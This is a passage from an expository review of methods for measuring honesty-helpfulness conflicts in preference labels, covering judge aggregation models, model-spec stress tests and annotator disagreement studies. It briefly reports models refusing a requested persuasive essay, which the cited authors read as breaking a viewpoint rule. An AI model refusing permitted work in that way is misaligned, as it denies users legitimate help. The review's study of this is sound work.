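If an overall verdict follows from the criterion scores, we can at least see which conflicts the judge had to resolve. Human raters' verdicts closely follow their own scores. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* examines 2,707 MultiPref comparisons in which a rater's scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored one answer without conflict. The rater's overall choice went against those scores in 16 cases, or 0.6%. When the researchers replaced the rater's scores with the average of three other people's, the figure rose to 28.8%. Most of the disagreement between raters therefore came from how they scored the criteria. A halo effect may explain some of the raters' consistency with their own scores, since a rater who already prefers an answer may score it higher on everything.

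People's overall choices are nearly as predictable when one criterion disagrees with the other three. In HUMAINE, a dataset with four human-judged criteria, the overall choice went against the majority in 3.9% of such cases. This doesn't help much with conflicts between honesty and helpfulness, because two criteria that disagree have no majority.

For model judges, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measured how much of the overall verdict the criterion scores fail to explain. They fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the criterion scores and lets the criteria interact. If R² is the share of variation that the regression explains, their measure is

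$$S=\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

The measure is 0.3 when R² is 0.91 and 0.5 when R² is 0.75. In tests with four older judges on 500 difficult chat prompts, it tended to be much larger than the measure of sensitivity to formatting. The researchers mainly attribute this to the benchmark's design. The comparison is loose because the two measures work differently, but a large unexplained part suggests that the overall verdict depends on something outside the rubric or on an unstated way of combining the criteria.

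### Contradictions in developers' own rules

AI developers also write much longer documents, often called model specifications, that set out how their models should behave and help determine the training signal. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for places where the rules in these documents conflict or leave too much open to interpretation.

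Language models wrote requests that set one value against another, using pairs drawn from a list of 3,307 values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a board meeting, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. The most obliging answer would present as certain a saving that the model has no way to verify.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Every request was designed to force a choice, so this result doesn't estimate how often values conflict in normal use.

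The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three other models as evaluators. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were similar, and on 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. Zhang and colleagues take these failures as a sign of faults in the specification, because if the rules were clear and consistent, more varied answers should make it more likely that at least one passes. Difficult requests could also produce both varied answers and more failures, but the researchers found real contradictions when they read the cases. For example, a rule to assume good intentions favours answering some risky research questions, but the safety rules weigh against answering them.

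Another conflict involves truthfulness directly. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals fit the specification's rules on factual accuracy, but according to Zhang and colleagues they violate a rule to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

The evaluators often disagreed about what the rules meant. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Their overall agreement was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

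In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. UltraFeedback's truthfulness instruction tells models not to make up facts, so this answer could score well on both truthfulness and helpfulness. If the definition also forbade misleading omissions, the answer could still score well on helpfulness but do badly on truthfulness. Comparing it with a more complete curriculum that the parent didn't want would then produce a recorded conflict.

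## Can a statistical model recover the correct labels?

Clearer rubrics can make judges agree more without making them more accurate, so we might try to correct the labels afterwards. When several judges label the same answers, their pattern of agreement gives some information about who is usually right. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used this pattern to estimate the correct labels and each judge's error rates together, from the labels alone. If their method worked for honesty and helpfulness, we could recalculate the conflict rate without checking any answers.

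### The Dawid-Skene model

The Dawid-Skene model is a latent-truth model, so it treats the correct label as something nobody observes. It assumes that each item has exactly one correct label, which is debatable for a quality like helpfulness. It describes each judge by a table of error rates. This table could belong to a judge who dislikes hedging and is comparing a direct answer with a hedged one for honesty:

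| | Judge picks the direct answer | Judge picks the hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer is more honest** | 95% | 5% |
| **Hedged answer is more honest** | 40% | 60% |

The table shows the bias only because it labels the answers "direct" and "hedged". Most datasets call them A and B, in no particular order. Under those labels, if the direct answer is better as often as the hedged one, the same judge is right 77.5% of the time whether A or B is better, and the bias looks like ordinary carelessness.

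The model also assumes that judges make errors independently for a given correct label. If A is more honest and one judge wrongly picks B, the next judge is no more likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Chloe are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be the more honest answer. Ana votes for A, and Ben and Chloe vote for B. Ana is nine times as likely to vote for A if A is better than if B is, so her vote multiplies the odds for A by 9. Ben's and Chloe's votes each multiply them by 30/70, or 3/7:

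$$9\times\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}=\frac{81}{49}\approx 1.65$$

Odds of 1.65 to 1 are a probability of 62%, so A wins even though most judges chose B. If a fourth judge with 70% accuracy also voted for B, A's probability would fall to 41% and B would win. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a weighted vote like this is the best possible rule when errors are independent and the weights are accurate.

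### Estimating the error rates

In practice we don't know that Ana is right 90% of the time. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) describes the usual solution, an algorithm called expectation-maximisation that alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Give every pair a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each judge's votes with the provisional labels to estimate that judge's error rates.
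3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every pair, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

From the second round on, the provisional labels are probabilities. A pair with a 62% probability that A is better counts as 0.62 of a pair in which A is better and 0.38 of a pair in which B is better.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label which response is better, A or B, in 100 pairs. All three agree on 45, Ana is outvoted on 13, Ben on 21 and Chloe on 21. For simplicity, assume that each judge's accuracy is the same whether A or B is better.

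| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Chloe's | Probability that Ana is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 4 | 86% | 72% | 47% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

The first round favours Ben and Chloe, because it counts them as right whenever they outvote Ana. The later rounds gradually remove this advantage.

The algorithm can do this because independent errors leave a trace in how often judges agree. If two judges have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and agree on a share s of the pairs, then

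$$2s-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

Ana agrees with Ben on 66% of pairs and with Chloe on 66%, but Ben and Chloe agree on only 58%. That gives three equations for three unknown accuracies, and the solution is 90%, 70% and 70%, assuming the judges are better than chance. With two judges there would be one equation for two unknowns. UltraFeedback has only one judge, so the method can't be used on its labels.

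### Difficult pairs and careless judges

The original model gives a judge the same error rates on every pair, although judges make most of their mistakes on close ones. GLAD, a variant from 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. The chance of a correct label is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-ab}}$$

where a is the judge's ability and b is how easy the item is. A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25.

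Because b is always positive, GLAD gives a competent judge at least a 50% chance of labeling even the hardest item correctly. It therefore cannot represent a pair that competent judges usually get wrong, such as a fluent false answer and a hedged true one.

MACE, a statistical model from 2013, separates judges who are trying from judges who are not. It gives each judge some probability of "spamming" on an item, which means ignoring the item and choosing a label out of habit (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, *NUTMEG*, 2025). A judge who picks at random on 20% of pairs and labels the rest correctly is right 90% of the time, because half of the random picks are correct. MACE describes a bored crowdworker better than it describes a language model that reads every answer and consistently misjudges some of them.

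### From corrected labels to a conflict rate

To estimate a conflict rate, we should infer the honesty and helpfulness labels together. Without ties, a pair can be in four states: A is better on both criteria, B is better on both, A is more honest and B more helpful, or B is more honest and A more helpful. Each judge's two labels also have four combinations, so the error table has four rows and four columns. The algorithm works as before and gives every pair a probability for each state. To get the estimated conflict rate, we add the probabilities of the two conflicting states for each pair and average the sums over all pairs.

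It would be simpler to fit honesty and helpfulness separately, but that would miss mistakes that a judge makes on both at once. Here are two judges who are each right 90% of the time on each criterion, labelling pairs in which A is truly better on both:

| Labels recorded | Judge whose errors are independent | Judge whose errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| A better on both | 81% | 90% |
| A more honest, B more helpful | 9% | 0% |
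| B more honest, A more helpful | 9% | 0% |
| B better on both | 1% | 10% |

The first judge records a false conflict in 18% of these pairs, and the second records none. Fitting each criterion separately would produce identical error tables for the two judges, because both have a 10% error rate on each criterion. Only the joint table shows that the second judge is an extreme case of the halo effect.

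Fitting the two criteria separately also leaves the conflict probability of each pair uncertain. If answer A has an 80% chance of being more honest and an 80% chance of being more helpful, the chance of a conflict could be anything from 0 to 40%. It is 32% if the two criteria are independent, but they may not be, because good answers are often both honest and helpful.

No published study appears to have fitted a joint model to honesty and helpfulness labels. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) fits each quality separately. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin et al., 2026) tests its method on the "better" and "safer" labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, but reports the results as two separate tasks. MultiPref has four human labels per pair, which could support a joint model of helpfulness and truthfulness if each person labelled enough pairs.

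### Judges who share a bias look reliable

The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the model. Suppose Ana is now right 80% of the time and makes her mistakes independently. Ben and Chloe are each right 70% of the time, but both dislike hedging, so they make mostly the same mistakes. They are both right on 65% of pairs, both wrong on 25%, and disagree on 10%.

Ben and Chloe agree on 90% of pairs, while Ana agrees with each of them on only 62%. The three equations now give Ben and Chloe an accuracy of 95% and Ana one of 63%. When Ben and Chloe outvote Ana, the model estimates her chance of being right at about 0.5%, but it is actually 61%.

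The model would not correct a dislike of hedging that all the judges share. If every judge underrates the honesty of hedged answers, the model will treat those ratings as accurate, and the corrected labels will contain the same error. It would then estimate too few or too many conflicts between honesty and helpfulness, depending on how the same hedges affected the helpfulness labels.

Language models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

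$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Dawid-Skene did little to help on Kohli's four datasets. It beat majority voting on one (89.5% against 88.7%), tied on one, and did slightly worse on the other two. It did much worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting got 70.1% of the "better" labels and 69.8% of the "safer" labels right, while Dawid-Skene got 55.1% and 54.8%. Correlated errors may not be the only cause of this drop.

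Choosing better judges doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up of Qwen3 models, all from one company, and finds that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent.

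Mixing models of different strength helped more. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones on RewardBench, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three strongest judges was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than that of the mixed panel of eleven (91.5%).

Hossain and colleagues also tested ten open-weight judges on UltraFeedback and found that they were equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones. A judge was presumably counted as wrong when it disagreed with GPT-4, which labeled the dataset. If the judges had the same biases as GPT-4, the mistakes they shared with it would count as correct.

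### Modelling the dependence

Two methods from 2026 try to account for shared errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence each other. If each vote vⱼ is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, the probability of a set of votes, given the correct label y, is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}v_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}v_jv_k\Bigr)$$

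The number hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to vote for A, and Wⱼₖ describes the link between judges j and k. A positive link makes them more likely to vote for A together. If every link is zero, the errors are independent and the model reduces to the Dawid-Skene model.

In a simpler version, the links between judges are the same whichever answer is correct, and the best rule is still a weighted vote. In the full version, the links can depend on which answer is correct, so the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agreed.

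In the researchers' example, judge 1 votes for B, and judges 2 and 3 vote for A. A model that assumes independence puts the probability of A at 97%. The correct figure is 4%, because judges 2 and 3 both vote for A in about 0.9% of cases when B is correct, but in only 0.03% when A is correct. The example is contrived, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong far more often than they are right. But the researchers also prove that the problem can persist when every judge is better than chance. With some patterns of dependence, a rule that assumes independence stays wrong on a fixed share of items however many judges we add.

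In tests of the method, six language models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same links for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, links depend on the label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

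These are substantial gains for a method that uses no correct labels. But with six judges, the model has 15 pairwise links to estimate for each label, and the researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 items to estimate them. They have not proved that their approximate estimation procedure finds the right values. The model also assumes that all dependence among the judges is between pairs.

A deeper problem is that the algorithm only sorts items into two groups by voting pattern, and we have to assume that those groups match the correct labels. If every judge reacted strongly to hedging, the groups might instead separate pairs where A is the direct answer from pairs where B is.

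CARE, the method from Zhao and colleagues, addresses this more openly. It assumes that judges respond to the true quality of an answer and also to confounders, irrelevant features such as length that influence many judges at once. With one confounder, the score that judge j gives answer i is roughly

$$\text{score}_{ij}=a_jq_i+b_jc_i+\text{error}_{ij}$$

where q is quality, c is the confounder, and a and b measure how strongly the judge responds to each. CARE estimates these hidden factors from the way the judges' scores vary together, while allowing some judges to be linked directly as well.

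Swapping q and c leaves the equation unchanged, so we can't tell from the scores alone which factor is quality. By default, the version of CARE for numerical scores assumes that quality is the factor the judges share most strongly. When this seems doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the factors against a small set of answers rated by people, or choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly. A second version, for categories and preferences, also needs three groups of judges whose errors are independent once we know the quality and the confounder.

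The researchers used between 11 and 20 small language models as judges on 12 datasets. The headline result is that CARE reduced the average error on UltraFeedback by 26.8% compared with majority voting, which is a poor way to combine numerical scores. Compared with a simple average, the reduction was 9%. The reference scores were GPT-4's, so a lower error means closer agreement with GPT-4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, CARE's version for preferences got 77.9% of the "better" labels right, compared with 73.4% for MACE, but MACE was slightly ahead on the "safer" labels (73.5% against 73.1%).

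CARE can also help identify a confounder. For a set of peer reviews, one factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. The researchers checked for length, sentence structure, formatting, numbers, citations and readability, but not for hedging.

CARE's default assumption is more doubtful for honesty than for general quality. Judges can easily agree that a coherent answer is better than a garbled one, so quality is probably the main thing their overall scores have in common. But the judges that Chen and colleagues tested usually missed the removal of a hedge, and reward models often score answers higher without one. If judges' scores reflect a shared bias against hedging more than a shared ability to recognise honesty, CARE would label the bias "honesty" and treat real honesty as the confounder.

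### Agreement between judges can't reveal every shared error

Checking whether the judges' votes are unusually similar can fail to reveal a shared bias. Hossain and colleagues showed this by reversing reference labels in UltraFeedback so that judges with a strong position bias, and the majority with them, were wrong together on up to 20% of the pairs. The majority vote became less reliable, but the measured correlation between the judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the ten judges appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent ones, up from 3.4.

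A statistical model's confidence doesn't reliably show when its labels are wrong, either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compared the majority vote of 17 language models with people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chat assistants. The majority was wrong 34.3% of the time. On the half of the items where a Dawid-Skene model was most certain, it was still wrong 22.2% of the time. The paper's own method reduced this to 19.5%, partly by swapping the order of the answers or changing the rubric and checking whether the verdicts changed. The paper describes the hidden quantity in its model as the panel's consensus, not the correct answer, and that description would also fit most of the models discussed here.

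### Too many error rates for a small dataset

Even when judges make independent errors, a latent-truth model needs enough items to estimate each judge's error rates. On a five-point scale, the Dawid-Skene table has 25 cells per judge. To test how much this matters, Ahn had five language models score summaries, dialogue responses and translations, then measured how closely the ranking from their combined scores matched people's ranking.

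On all 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene reached a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human scores, versus 0.521 for a simple average. On random sets of 50 summaries, the advantage almost disappeared, at 0.529 versus 0.526. On sets of 50 translations, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the average.

Ahn proposes a simpler model that places every text on one quality scale. It uses five numbers per judge instead of 25, one for how closely the judge's scores follow quality and four for the cutoffs between the five possible scores. On 50 summaries this model reached 0.550, but the five judges in this test differed a lot in reliability. On 30 randomly chosen panels, the model usually beat Dawid-Skene at that sample size, but its average lead over a simple mean was less than 0.01 on each of the three datasets.

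A joint model of honesty and helpfulness would need far more data. If judges score both qualities from 1 to 5, an answer can receive 25 combinations of scores, and a full error table has 625 cells per judge. Reducing the scores to "A is better" or "B is better" for each quality cuts this to 16 cells, but discards ties and the size of the differences. A researcher with a few hundred pairs would probably have to use the smaller table.

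### Spending a few trusted labels

Trusted labels, which come from people who have checked the answers carefully, can reveal errors that all the judges share. One way to use them is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, labels with a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. Dawid-Skene's probabilities need a large adjustment when many judges share errors. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined 38 judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and measured the log loss, a penalty that grows quickly as a model gives higher probability to a wrong label. Dawid-Skene's loss was 1.68, while answering "50%" every time would have given only 0.69. Dawid-Skene was right on 70.9% of the pairs, about as often as majority voting, but its probabilities were far too extreme because it counted 38 overlapping opinions as independent evidence.

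Calibration on half of the labelled pairs reduced the loss to 0.014, which is hard to believe. Each wrong label adds at least 0.69 to the total, so with an average of 0.014, at most 2% of the labels can be wrong. Rescaling probabilities that favour the right answer 71% of the time should not normally achieve that. Perhaps nearly all the correct labels in the test were coded the same way, so the calibration could succeed by always predicting that label. Li concludes that we should keep weak judges and calibrate the whole panel, but these results are not strong evidence for that.

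A judge who is right only 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because we can reverse the first judge's verdicts. But we need some trusted labels to find out which kind of judge we have.

Hossain and colleagues instead used 100 trusted labels to choose between four ways of selecting the most reliable majority verdicts. Under their strictest test, this improved precision by 0.12 percentage points over always using the same method, a gain that could easily be due to chance. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, the procedure led them to plain majority voting every time.

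For the conflict rate, it may be better to use trusted labels without any latent-truth model. We don't need to correct every label to estimate how many conflicts are real. We can check a random sample of the recorded conflicts and a random sample of the pairs with no recorded conflict. If r is the recorded conflict rate, v is the share of recorded conflicts that turn out to be real, and m is the share of the other pairs that turn out to hide a conflict, then

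$$\text{true conflict rate}=rv+(1-r)m$$

UltraFeedback's recorded conflict rate is 18.1%. In a hypothetical check of 100 pairs recorded as conflicts and 100 other pairs, suppose 40 of the first group and 2 of the second turn out to be real conflicts. The estimated true rate is then 0.181 × 0.40 + 0.819 × 0.02, or about 8.9%, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. This calculation works even if every judge has the same bias, because it makes no assumption about how their errors are related.

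The method assumes that the trusted labels are right. The people who provide them should know the correct answers, so that an assertive tone doesn't sway them. They should also agree on what "helpful" means, or the result will depend on who provided the labels.

### A different correct label for each group

All the models so far assume that each item has one correct label for everyone, so they treat a consistent minority view as a series of mistakes. NUTMEG, the model from Ivey and colleagues, assumes instead that each group of annotators has its own correct label for each item. Otherwise it works much like MACE. An annotator who is paying attention gives their group's label, and one who is spamming chooses out of habit. NUTMEG estimates how often each person spams and which label each group would give.

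In the village school example, one group of annotators might find the confident guess more helpful, while another might prefer the answer that explains how to find the date. Dawid-Skene would tend to treat the smaller group as unreliable. NUTMEG could keep both groups' helpfulness labels and give a separate conflict rate for each group.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, because only a simulation can supply every group's true opinion. They created 150 annotators, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other, who together gave five labels to each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older models became less accurate about the minority's opinion, while NUTMEG still recovered most of it. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

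Recovering a small group's opinion takes many more labels per item. With 10% spam and disagreement on a fifth of the items, NUTMEG recovered the minority's opinion 92% of the time from five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of annotators. When the minority made up only 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach that accuracy.

The results on real data were mixed. The researchers used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators whose gender, age, race and education were known. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly, and the researchers suspect that opinions on it did not vary systematically between these groups.

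NUTMEG needs each annotator's group as an input, and the groups have to match the real disagreement. Age or education may have little to do with whether someone thinks a helpful answer should please the user. Researchers could ask annotators directly how they understand helpfulness, or group them by how they have labelled other answers. Ivey and colleagues suggest the second method but have not tested it. But annotators who dislike hedging would probably end up in the same group, and NUTMEG would then record their shared mistakes about honesty as that group's correct labels.

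## When judges disagree, how can error be told from a difference in values?

NUTMEG can mistake a group's shared error for its opinion because labels record what people chose but not why. If each person labels a pair only once, the labels also don't show whether the same people would disagree again.

### Why one label per person is not enough

Suppose 100 people each say once which of two answers is more helpful, and 60 choose A. Perhaps everyone leans slightly towards A and would choose it 60% of the time. Perhaps 60 people would always choose A and 40 would always choose B. Or perhaps 20 people would always choose A and the other 80 see no difference, but the form doesn't allow a tie, so 40 of them pick A and 40 pick B.

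When labels split 60/40 in favor of A over B, the votes for B may be noise, they may be the settled view of a large minority, or most people may have no view to record. Collecting labels from more people doesn't show which explanation is right, because the split would still be 60/40 in all three cases.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one forced choice per person reveals only the average leaning of a population. A person's leaning is their chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B, so it runs from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A). All three populations have an average leaning of 0.2, but they differ in how far individual leanings vary around it. Measuring that variation requires asking the same people twice.

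### Asking the same person again

Let D(different) be the chance that two randomly chosen people give different labels to a pair, and D(same) the chance that one person gives different labels on two occasions. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of people's leanings.

To prove this, let each label for A be +1 and each label for B be −1. The product of two labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so its average is 1 − 2D. For two different people, this average equals the square of the average leaning. For one person asked twice, it equals the average of the squared leanings. The second average minus the first is, by definition, the variance of the leanings.

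| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Two firm camps | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 20 choose A, 80 see no difference | 48% | 40% | 0.16 |

Now suppose two people disagree on a pair 40% of the time, and the same person, asked twice, gives different answers 25% of the time. The gap is 15 percentage points, so τ is 0.30. τ reaches its maximum of 1 only when half of the people always choose A and the other half always choose B.

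A τ of 0.30 can come from populations with very different minority shares, so it does not mean that 30% of people hold the minority view. In one such population, 82% of people favour A, 18% favour B, and everyone picks their favourite about 85% of the time. In another, only 3% always choose B, 47% always choose A, and the other half pick at random.

A "no preference" option would help tell these two apart if the people picking at random are in fact undecided. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the option reveals how often people have no strict preference, which repeated forced choices cannot. They also simulated a developer who must choose whether to treat disagreement on a pair as noise, tailor answers to different users, or ask for more information. With single forced choices, the developer did little better than guessing, and needed both repeated choices and the extra option to choose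 reliably among all three. The simulated data fitted the theory's assumptions exactly, so the result illustrates the proof but is little evidence about real annotators.

Measuring τ precisely for one pair would take several hundred people, each labeling it twice. But the equation also holds for averages, so a researcher can estimate the average persistent disagreement in a dataset by collecting a few repeat labels on each of many pairs, though this won't show which pairs the disagreement comes from.

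The equation assumes that a person's two labels are independent once we know their leaning, which fails if people remember their first answer. If a fifth of the people in the example remember their first answer and repeat it, self-disagreement falls from 25% to 20% and the estimate of τ rises from 0.30 to 0.40, because some noise is counted as stable preference. Leaving a long gap between the two sessions and swapping the order of the answers both make this less likely. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both and still found high stability, but its participants rated how similar two answers were, and it is probably easier to be consistent about that than about which answer is better.

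The other limit is more serious for honesty. Someone who thinks "honest" means "sounds sure" will choose the confident guess about the village school every time, and so adds to τ just as much as someone with different values. Saravanan and colleagues note that τ can reflect a different reading of the rubric. Language models are an extreme case. A model that always returns its most probable verdict never disagrees with itself, so any disagreement between two such models would count as persistent, even if one of them is biased.

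### How often people contradict themselves

Few researchers have asked people to compare the same two chatbot answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so in a study of whether people like answers that draw on their personal details. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

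They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences would be expected to be more consistent, but with so few comparisons the difference between the two groups could be chance. Even the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points.

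If we treat the remaining 32% as reversals and assume everyone is equally consistent, each label matches the person's usual choice about 80% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). If people labelled honesty and helpfulness this unreliably, with independent errors, they would record a conflict in 32% of the pairs that had none. This estimate may be too high, because some of the 32% could have been changes to "about the same", and because participants gave an overall preference, which may be less stable than a score for one criterion.

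We can't tell from the study how much disagreement between people is persistent. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so we have D(same) but not D(different).

### Separating the judge from the answer

With numerical scores, we can split the variation further. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from psychology and survey research that divides the variation in labels into four parts. The first comes from the item, which may be hard for everyone. The second comes from the annotator, who may be strict or lenient on every item. The third, the interaction, is how a particular annotator responds to a particular item. The fourth is situational noise, such as tiredness or distraction.

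Suppose Maria and Tom each score two answers to the village school question for helpfulness, on two occasions.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| How to find the date | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

The second answer scores one point higher than the guess on average, which is the item part. Maria's scores are one point higher than Tom's on average, which is the annotator part. If these were the only effects, Maria would give the guess a 4 and Tom would give it a 3. Maria actually gives it a 5 and Tom averages 2, and these one-point differences from the expected scores are the interaction. The change in Tom's score for the guess from 1 to 3 is noise.

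If both judges had scored the answers only once, we couldn't have separated the interaction from the noise, since Tom's 1 might have come from either. Only the interaction affects which answer wins, because Maria's leniency raises both of her scores equally and cancels out when we compare the two answers.

The interaction still need not be a difference in values, because Tom may know that the date is wrong. Chew and colleagues therefore describe two versions of their model, one in which each item has a single true label and one in which the true label can vary between annotators. They also describe a test of which version fits a task better. They tried this approach on labels for whether one sentence follows from another and found evidence of all four parts. Nobody seems to have applied it to honesty and helpfulness scores.

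### What people disagree about

Another approach is to read the answers that divided people and work out why. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained every annotator's labels, including those for HelpSteer2 pairs that the original release had left out because people disagreed too much. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition.

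The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
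| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports only the weaker claim that divided pairs usually contain something people could reasonably differ over, such as one answer being much longer. It doesn't show that the annotators differed for that reason, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and three of them classifying the same pairs agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). It also doesn't show whether someone who chose the shorter answer would choose it again, so a careless choice can't be distinguished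 from a firm preference for brevity.

The study also classifies disagreements about which answer is better overall, or more helpful overall in HelpSteer2, so it bears only indirectly on honesty. None of its ten causes of disagreement is a conflict between honesty and helpfulness. The closest is refusal over capabilities, where one answer says the model can't do something and the other tries. In the study's example, a user types a garbled sum; one answer says it is impossible to evaluate and the other offers a possible interpretation. This cause accounts for only 4% of divided pairs in each dataset. But if nearly all judges prefer the attempt, such pairs won't be counted as disagreements, however often honesty and helpfulness conflict in them.

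Errors are also relevant, at 14% and 24%. When one answer contains a false claim, two annotators with identical values may choose differently if only one notices it. Errors may be undercounted, since the researchers could miss a plausible falsehood as easily as the annotators did.

The second half of the study tested whether reward models can tell divided pairs from agreed ones. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so Zhang and colleagues tried using a small gap between two scores as a sign that people would be divided. This method did slightly worse than chance, at 0.44 to 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers' own reward models, which also predict how widely people's scores will vary, reached 0.58 to 0.65, which is better but still weak.

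The researchers say that ordinary reward models favour one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones, but this overstates the result for one model, which was trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores. That model separated the answers by 1.57 points when people agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most people called a tie, and 1.22, about halfway between, when they were divided. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where people had strong preferences in opposite directions.

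A prompted language model was more clearly wrong. People who disagree about the same two answers may all have good reasons, yet the model picked a winner about as often when annotators were divided (73.8% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). It also consistently favoured one way of handling ambiguous prompts, giving an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Asking is often the more candid response to an unclear question, so a judge with this preference would tend to rate candour as unhelpful.

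### Do the labels express preferences at all?

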